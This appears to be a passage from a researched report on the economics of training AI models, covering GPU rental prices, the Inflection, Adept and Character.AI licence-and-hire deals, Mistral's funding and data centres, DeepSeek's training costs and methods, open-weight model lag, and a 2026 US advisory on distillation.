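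Concentration had more influence on which buyers went without chips. Lenders wanted five-year commitments from companies with strong credit, so neoclouds built for the few customers that could make them. For most of 2026, almost all new capacity went into such contracts and the market for anything under three years nearly stopped, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). If the same total demand had come from fifty small developers, they could not have reserved the chips on those terms. They might have faced the same high prices, but none would have competed with a buyer that could take 24,000 chips for five years.

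SpaceX's price cut also suggests that small buyers had been paying extra because they had few alternatives. Before the cut, small buyers paid roughly 25–55% more per chip than Anthropic and Google did. Small clusters cost more to sell and support, but those costs are unlikely to have disappeared in a week.

### Whether small buyers can use the spare capacity

Conditions have improved most for companies that need a modest number of chips for inference or fine-tuning. Renting 64 H200s for a year costs about $2.8 million at $5 per chip-hour, compared with $3.7 million at the November market price. Nvidia and several neoclouds are also adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SemiAnalysis expects the added capacity to help new laboratories that long-term contracts had shut out.

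Much of this capacity will not arrive until 2027, and some of it is sold in very large lots. 凤凰网 reports that buyers could reserve 20,000 GB300s from February. Even at July's price of $6.75 per GPU-hour, renting them all for a year would cost almost $1.2 billion. A small developer needs a neocloud or broker to divide such a cluster, and will probably pay for that. A sublet can be smaller and start sooner, but it usually can't outlast the original tenant's contract.

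Developers that want to pre-train a model have gained less. During training, chips have to exchange results after every step, so slow connections leave them idle. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast networking, but rising sharply for large, well-connected ones. The investor Gavin Baker put the limit lower, saying that companies looking for 1,024 chips or more still couldn't find enough, even above November's prices (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)). Both have an interest in high rents, Musk because his company rents out chips and Baker because he was an early Nvidia investor. But SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others that were already running, so that it could keep its own large cluster for training.

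For a developer the size of MiniMax, even the cheaper H200s are expensive by earlier standards. The 3.4-million-GPU-hour training run described earlier would cost about $7 million at $2 an hour, but $17 million at SpaceX's reduced price of $5, not counting the experiments needed to prepare for it.

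## Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Mistral: start-ups that trained general models

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Mistral each raised at least $150 million and pre-trained their own general models. People from the leading laboratories started all four between 2021 and 2023. In 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders, Amazon hired Adept's and Google hired Character.AI's. Each also licensed the technology of the start-up it hired from. Inflection then turned to business customers, Adept to software agents and Character.AI to entertainment chatbots. Mistral stayed independent and raised another €3 billion in September 2026.

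### Money, chips and models

Inflection had the most money and the largest computing plans of the three. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 Inflection announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. Some of the new money came as cloud credit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*.

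Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave and Nvidia. Meta later trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, Inflection's full cluster could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a supportive companion. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's 2023 model trailed GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. By March 2024, a newer model, Inflection 2.5, had made Pi roughly as capable as many competitors in general ability.

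Adept built agents that followed written instructions to operate programs on a user's computer. One agent could find job candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a customer database. The agents ran on Adept's own language and vision-language models. Adept had raised $415 million by March 2023, at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play celebrities and invented characters. The company raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, according to *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024).

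At OpenAI's 2024 rate of spending on R&D compute, all the money Inflection had raised would have lasted less than four months. Adept's money would have lasted one month, and Character.AI's $150 million would have lasted 11 days.

### The reasons the companies gave

In an August 2024 post, Character.AI explained that many more pre-trained models had become available since its founding, so it could use other developers' models alongside its own and put more resources into post-training and new products (quoted in Willison, 2024). In October its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, gave another explanation, telling the Financial Times that competing in language models had become "insanely expensive" and that frontier training was hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget".

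The two explanations are compatible, because a company that can get a good pre-trained model from someone else has less reason to pay for its own, and even less as training costs rise.

Adept said that pursuing both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", GeekWire reported. Adept had also explored selling itself outright to several companies, including Meta.

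The evidence on Inflection comes mainly from the UK CMA's review of its deal with Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development because Pi had so few users. The CMA also heard that moving to Microsoft gave the team the money to continue its work on consumer AI.

All these statements came from interested parties. An executive who gives up on a model would rather blame the price of chips than the product, and Microsoft had a legal reason to describe Inflection as weak. Adept's attempts to sell itself are stronger evidence, because a company that can raise money easily has less reason to look for a buyer.

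### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer purchases the company's shares and takes on its debts and legal risks along with its technology, brand and customer contracts. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the start-up for permission to use its technology and offers its employees jobs. Investors can receive money from the licence fee, but the start-up still exists and keeps its products and liabilities.

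| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported payment | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million | almost the whole team | sold models to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | undisclosed | about two-thirds of staff | built agents on its existing models |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | both founders and about 30 researchers | ran its chatbots increasingly on others' models |

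All three licences were non-exclusive, so each start-up could license the same technology to others. Under US merger rules, an exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, which the buyer may have to report in advance. Non-exclusive licences and hiring generally don't count as asset purchases.

Critics accused the buyers of using this structure to avoid merger review, which Microsoft denied. Fortune (2024) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson said the payment was needed to compensate Inflection's investors fully and to prevent claims that the departing employees were taking trade secrets. The FTC opened an investigation into the Microsoft deal and reportedly examined Amazon's as well.

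Microsoft's agreement with Inflection covered more than the licence and the hiring, although Microsoft bought no shares. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any claims over the hiring, enlarged an existing line of credit, and lent some of the hired engineers back to Inflection for a transition period. It also gained access to computing clusters.

Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money before hiring its team. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) argues that control over infrastructure, models and distribution allows large technology companies to pick winners and losers. Inflection partly fits that argument, since a company that had helped finance it was also the obvious destination for its team when the start-up struggled. As with Anthropic, though, the investment had also helped the start-up enter the market.

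A company that hires a start-up's founders may not keep them for long. By February 2026, four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon had left, according to GeekWire. One went to the data company Databricks after four months, and two joined Meta after about a year. The fourth, Adept's former chief executive David Luan, had led the Amazon laboratory that built the Nova Act agent.

### The UK review of Microsoft and Inflection

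The main legal question in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) was whether a merger had taken place. For a merger, UK law requires two "enterprises" to have come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so it need not be a company.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", much as an employer does when hiring on the open market. Employees had resigned individually, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Inflection still owned its technology and ran Pi.

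The CMA looked at the economic effect instead. Microsoft had gained nearly the whole team, along with the team's shared knowledge, projects and ways of working, and the team continued at least its consumer work inside Microsoft. Microsoft could not have achieved the same effect by buying those assets separately. AI products go out of date quickly without the people who develop them, so the CMA held that the core team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise. The licence strengthened that finding but wasn't essential to it.

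The deal also had to pass a size test, and Inflection's UK revenue was too small for the one based on turnover. The CMA instead used the share-of-supply test, which requires the combined businesses to supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services. Together, they received 60–70% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024.

Nearly all of that share came from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI as part of Microsoft because it considered that Microsoft's investment gave it material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's own Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5% of visits or less, or at most 10% together. On this measure, a buyer without a large chatbot business could have hired the same team without meeting the test, although the CMA has wide discretion over how it defines a category and might have found another measure.

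The CMA established that it could review the deal, then cleared it on September 4, 2024. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the data and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share did not grow in early 2024, while several rivals were growing. Inflection promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as its main advantage, but few competitors had evaluated it, and the CMA concluded that rivals could easily copy features that customers came to value.

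The website data probably understate Pi's use, since people could also reach it through a phone app, WhatsApp, text messages and Instagram. The CMA acknowledged that the figures left out apps. It also checked monthly active users, though it didn't have enough data to calculate shares, and again found a small business that wasn't gaining on its rivals. Microsoft rarely mentioned Inflection as a competitor in its internal documents.

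The CMA's decision shows that hiring a start-up's team can count as a merger in the UK, but the CMA is unlikely to block it if the team's product has attracted few users. Many unprofitable start-ups that run short of money for training will have few users.

### What was left of the three companies

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and offered its model to businesses, including through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In June 2023 it had been building one of the world's largest AI clusters, but in August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips.

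About 20 employees stayed at Adept, according to AWSInsider (2024). The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reported that Adept would continue independently and receive a licence fee, but that Amazon did not disclose the terms. Adept stopped pursuing general intelligence and concentrated on agents.

Character.AI kept roughly 100 people, mostly in engineering, product development and post-training. The researchers who left had mainly worked on pre-training. According to Futurism, the company later relied on open-weight models and had always struggled to earn revenue.

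### Mistral's investors and customers

Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. They raised €105 million within about a month, €385 million in December 2023 and €600 million in June 2024, for a total of about €1.1 billion. Mistral had less money than Inflection when the three American start-ups made their deals.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes lithography machines for advanced chip factories, led Mistral's next funding round in September 2025. It invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion total and received a stake of about 11%. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion (Servan, 2026, *Mistral AI*).

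A year later, Samsung led a €3 billion funding round for Mistral at a valuation above €21 billion. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the round, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the existing shareholder PSG Equity also took part and that Mistral planned to spend some of the money on research.

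Microsoft is a small shareholder in Mistral and sells its models through Azure. The CMA examined that partnership too and found that it did not qualify for merger review (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral.

Mistral earns most of its money by installing models and agents for large organisations. It sends engineers to integrate the software into customers' work, and its Forge product lets customers train models on their own data. Annualised recurring revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and Mistral expected it to pass $1 billion during 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026).

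Those figures describe the rate of sales at one moment, so Mistral's revenue for all of 2026 could be well below $1 billion. Even the February rate was about 1.7 times MiniMax's in the first half of the year, but it was far below Anthropic's $17.0 billion in a single quarter.

Some European customers want a supplier outside American control. US law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, and a government may worry that a foreign supplier could cut off its service during a dispute. A customer can run an open-weight model in its own data centre, where the developer never sees the data. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

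Demand for a European supplier protects Mistral in a way that a better benchmark score can't, because American companies can't meet that demand by spending more on training. The protection is limited, though, because American cloud companies have responded with separate European services, and customers can run Chinese or American open-weight models themselves. Mistral also still buys its chips from Nvidia, an American company.

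The German company Aleph Alpha made a similar appeal to governments and manufacturers as a European developer, and in 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding. In 2024 it moved from building large general models to making software that helps organisations use AI. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that just having a European language model was not a sufficient business.

### Mistral's chips and data centres

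Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, which it released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. That is about a seventh as many chips as Inflection had planned to use two years earlier. The model has 675 billion parameters but activates only 41 billion for each token.

Mistral has not said how long the run took. If it lasted three months at 30% utilisation, it would have used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what Llama 3 405B needed. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would have cost about $19 million, not counting experiments. A company with Mistral's funds could afford several such runs, whereas Inflection's plan required it to keep a far larger cluster in use.

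Mistral's smaller budget limited the quality of its models. When it released Large 3, Mistral said the model ranked second among open-weight models that answer without a long reasoning process, and sixth among all open-weight models, in a ranking based on users' blind comparisons. Closed models from the leading developers ranked higher still. In July 2026, according to CFi.CN, Mistral was still trying to narrow the gap with the best models and planned a new open-weight model for that summer.

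Mistral has also started to build its own capacity. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to buy 13,800 GB300s for a data centre near Paris. Each GB300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the purchase is equivalent to about 35,000 H100s. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers, was using about 18 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

The loan brings a fixed cost that Mistral didn't have when it only rented. If Mistral repays it in equal instalments over five years at 8% interest, the payments would come to about $208 million a year, which is half of its February revenue rate but only a fifth of the $1 billion it expected to reach. Mistral can make these payments if sales grow as planned, but if sales stall, it can't return the chips as it could rented ones at the end of a lease.

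Mistral plans to invest a total of about $4.56 billion in European data centres. The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, including any surrounding equipment it covers. If Mistral spent the full amount on GB300s at that price, it would have about 76,000 of them, or 190,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and part of the money will go to buildings and power supply instead.

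Mistral intends to rent out some of this capacity. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists a cloud service that offers infrastructure for training and inference. Renting to others can keep the chips in use between Mistral's own training runs, but it also puts Mistral in competition with neoclouds and hyperscalers that can borrow more cheaply.

Mistral raised about $3.5 billion in September 2026, its largest round. That would have paid for roughly a month of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter.

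### Why three gave up and one continued

The cost of computing mattered to Inflection, Adept and Character.AI because none of them had a business that could pay for the next model. Mistral's early revenue was also small, but it trained cheaper models and sold them to organisations. Cost alone does not explain why the three American companies left, because Mistral stayed even though it had raised less than Inflection by mid-2024 and competed with the same leading firms.

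Weak demand for its chatbot, Pi, best explains what happened to Inflection. Pi was free, had few users and wasn't gaining any, and the CMA found little evidence that rivals saw it as a threat. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also had 5% or less of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, but this was less dangerous for Mistral because it sold mainly to businesses.

Character.AI, by contrast, had many users but earned little from them. It drew 5–10% of the visits in the CMA's data, behind only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at the start of 2024. In *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*, Huang and Martineau report that its user growth slowed sharply in late summer 2024. Google had announced its deal on August 2, so the slowdown probably doesn't explain why Character.AI accepted. Adept is harder to judge because it had not yet released the full product it planned for 2024.

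Google's payment to Character.AI was also very attractive. It was 2.7 times the company's valuation of the previous year and 18 times the $150 million it had raised. Owners who care only about expected value should accept an offer if

offer > p × V − I

where p is the chance of success, V is what the company would then be worth, and I is the further money it needs. Suppose success would make Character.AI worth $20 billion. If it needed no more money, the owners should refuse $2.7 billion only if they saw a better than 13.5% chance of success. If it needed another $5 billion for training, the chance would have to exceed 38.5%.

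As the example shows, cost and generous offers are hard to separate as explanations because the same offer looks better when the next model is expensive. The offer to Inflection was much less generous, since the reported $650 million was less than half of what the company had raised. Its investors could recover the rest only from the company's unspent money or its remaining business.

The founders' preferences also mattered. Suleyman and his team could keep working on consumer AI at Microsoft, with far more computing power and without having to raise money. Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google, a company they already knew. Mistral's founders had similar backgrounds and presumably similar opportunities, but the company said in 2026 that it was not considering a sale and hoped to list its shares eventually.

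Mistral also found investors with reasons to back it besides financial return. A European public fund may value having a local developer, and ASML and Samsung sell to the chip industry, which benefits when more companies buy computing capacity. The American start-ups depended more on financial investors and on large technology companies that were building rival models. According to Lazzaro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 not to back competitors such as Anthropic and xAI.

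### Later deals and new entrants

Three of these four start-ups exited, but 75% is not a reliable failure rate for such start-ups, because these four are well known for what happened to them. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every start-up that raised money to train general models in a given period, and a rule for what counts as failure. Character.AI would be hard to classify because it gave up pre-training, but its owners did well and its chatbots stayed online.

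Licence-and-hire deals also spread to companies that didn't train general language models. Amazon made one with the robotics developer Covariant in 2024, and *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* compares that deal with the Inflection and Character.AI deals. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the programming start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion for a similar deal with the chip designer Groq that December. Training costs can't be the main reason for all these deals, since buyers also want people with scarce skills and a quick deal.

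Investors have continued to fund new developers. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in 2025, and so did Reflection AI, which plans to build open-weight frontier models. Each raised more in one round than Inflection raised in total as an independent developer. Even so, two of Thinking Machines Lab's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

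xAI got further than any of these start-ups and reached the frontier, but it too ended up inside a larger company, SpaceX.

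## DeepSeek: near-frontier models on a smaller budget

DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in China in 2023, trains models that come close to the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' compute. It releases their weights openly and publishes detailed accounts of its methods. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. That figure covers only the chip time for the final training run, though it became famous as the price of a near-frontier model.

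### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute came to

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about an eleventh of what Llama 3 405B needed. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

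| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The cluster had 2,048 H800s, so pre-training took about 54 days. These figures imply that each chip performed about 343 trillion operations a second, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training on the same chip, so DeepSeek's GPU-hours are plausible.

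DeepSeek notes that the total excludes its earlier research and its tests of architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, data collection and the training of other models. One of those models, from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, supplied examples for V3's post-training, which may be why that stage took so little chip time.

The $2 rent is also hypothetical, since DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the cluster cost about $82 million, though DeepSeek could reuse it for later models. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for roughly 10–23% of spending on R&D compute. If DeepSeek spent in the same proportions, the R&D compute for V3 cost $25–58 million.

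### The methods that saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while shared experts process every token. Running all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match V3 with far fewer parameters.

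A router can learn to send most tokens to a few experts, so the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment doesn't change how the experts' outputs are weighted.

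Experts also sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them. The H800's connections are slow, and without a workaround V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchange one batch of data while they calculate another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because connections between servers are about a third as fast as those inside one.

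The compressed attention memory mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a language model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve. V3 instead stores one short list per token and reconstructs the key and value from it. In a layer with 128 attention heads, each using 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, ordinary attention stores 32,768 numbers per token. A compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, takes less than a fiftieth of the space.

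DeepSeek also did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which in theory run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits can express only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can ruin the precision of the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, and added the results at higher precision. It kept the most sensitive parts of the network in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

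### DeepSeek's models and chips in 2026

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V3's successor, which the company released as a preview in two sizes in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times V3's total. The smaller V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the pre-trained Flash still beat the pre-trained V3.2, the company's December 2025 model, on most benchmarks.

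If the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, pre-training V4-Pro took about 7.9 million GPU-hours. That would cost $16 million at $2 an hour, or $39 million at the $5 that SpaceX wanted for H200s in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, more than twice as much as V4-Pro. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about seven times the compute used for V4-Pro.

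V4's main technical advance is in handling long texts. The model merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, and some layers then use only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 to generate each new token, and 10% as much memory for keys and values. This matters most for software agents, which may read a whole code repository before writing any code.

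DeepSeek judged V4-Pro slightly weaker at reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put itself three to six months behind the frontier. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reported that it upgraded V4-Pro in August. DeepSeek then released V4.1-Flash in September. An October update to V4.1-Flash cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan, according to the investment researchers 海豚研究 (2026) in *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？*. They think V4.1-Flash competes with the leaders' lighter models, such as GPT-6 Luna, and don't consider it a breakthrough at the frontier.

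Chips are a harder problem for DeepSeek than methods. US export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell in China, and Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he expected Huawei to deliver the first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 the main training chip for its next model, V5, in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper.

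In June a Huawei-led team reported post-training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 older Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). But Chinese chips have done better at inference than at training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Pre-training a frontier model would take ten thousand chips or more, and 海豚研究 expect the difficulty to be keeping that many connected and recovering when some fail. They don't expect a full verdict before 2028.

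### Whether DeepSeek counts as small

DeepSeek started with more resources than a typical start-up. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early work and had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. That is about 24 times as many chips as the cluster that trained V3 had, although many of the 50,000 were slower models made for the Chinese market.

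Even if all 50,000 chips had matched the H100, they would have equalled only 3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's sales are also small compared with the leaders'. 海豚研究 put its annualised revenue at 6.7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, compared with Anthropic's $68 billion. Yet 海豚研究 values DeepSeek at roughly $70 billion, about 75 times DeepSeek's revenue and three times Mistral's valuation.

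DeepSeek is therefore small only compared with the frontier developers. A start-up without a wealthy parent company could copy V3's published methods and might afford its final training run, but it would struggle to pay for the years of experiments behind it.

### How far open-weight models trail

DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag agrees fairly well with outside measurements. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than it. Epoch then counted the days since that date and averaged the results.

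The word "significantly" matters because every index score is uncertain. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of them, which is a generous test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on April 20, 2026, illustrates the stricter test. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on the day it was released, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

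Epoch's estimate probably understates the gap, for two reasons that Epoch gives. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see and prepare for, and the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* tests the first point by comparing eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Specialised tests give different estimates of the gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results for cyber skills and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index to compare one new model with the first closed model that reached its score.

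| What the comparison measures | Lag of open-weight models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| General index, generous test, January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General index, strict test, same period | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| General index, one model (GLM-5.2), June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
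| Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

Most of these results fit a lag of four months on familiar tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar ones. The lag has not been shrinking. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, and in the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning models or agents, until others work out how to replicate it.

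The lag limits how long the leaders can charge a premium for a new model. If the period in the earlier break-even example is four months instead of six, the developer must sell about 28 trillion tokens a day, up from 18 trillion, to recover $5 billion. In practice, many customers stay longer because they are used to a supplier or because the leader has released a better model by then.

The lag of open-weight models is weaker evidence about small developers, because some of the largest companies in the industry, including Alibaba, Google and Meta, have also released open-weight models.

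### The share of use that open-weight models have won

In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which attributes the shift to companies using cheaper models for work that doesn't need the best one. Seven months earlier, open-weight models had handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens.

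OpenRouter data overstates their position, because most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't go through it. Share of tokens also overstates share of revenue. Tunguz (2026) calculates that, with nine tokens of input for each token of output, DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost roughly 90% less than GPT-5.2 in July. If two models each handle half of a market's tokens and one charges a tenth of the other's price, the cheaper one earns only 9% of the revenue. But by the same calculation, the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2.

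A developer of open-weight models also earns nothing directly when other companies run them or build products on them, as Cursor has done with its programming tools. Governments restrict some of the other ways to sell the models. 海豚研究 report that a US Department of Homeland Security ban keeps American software companies from including DeepSeek's models in their products. Chinese export rules on models above two trillion parameters affect Moonshot's plan to sell Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below that limit, but a successor might exceed it.

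### How distillation lowers a follower's costs

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Those outputs can include worked reasoning as well as answers. Without the teacher, the developer would need experts to write that reasoning or long reinforcement learning to discover it. The developer pays for the teacher's outputs but not for the research and failed experiments that went into building it.

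Training a student model by distillation is cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a case in which about four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 600 GPU-hours at V3's training throughput. At $2 an hour, that costs $1,200. Larger efforts cost more, and the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would cost $1 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

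Distillation works less well for small students. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%. Students can also do well on the benchmarks they were trained for and poorly on other tasks. For skills that depend on trial and error, a developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but not by the factor of ten or more that separates many followers from the leaders.

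### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory on industrial-scale distillation campaigns (2026) describes billions of tokens extracted through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to how the companies allegedly gained access, through resellers that disguised where requests came from and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared, in breach of the American companies' terms.

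The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. It does omit that cost, but DeepSeek never presented the figure as the full cost of development, and buying the data may not have added much to it. The larger saving came from the teacher models, whose training American companies had already paid for.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two can't have contributed to the original V3 of December 2024 or R1 of January 2025, though they could have helped with later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to have contributed to the originals. The list is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built its original V3 and R1, though it is better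 evidence about its later work.

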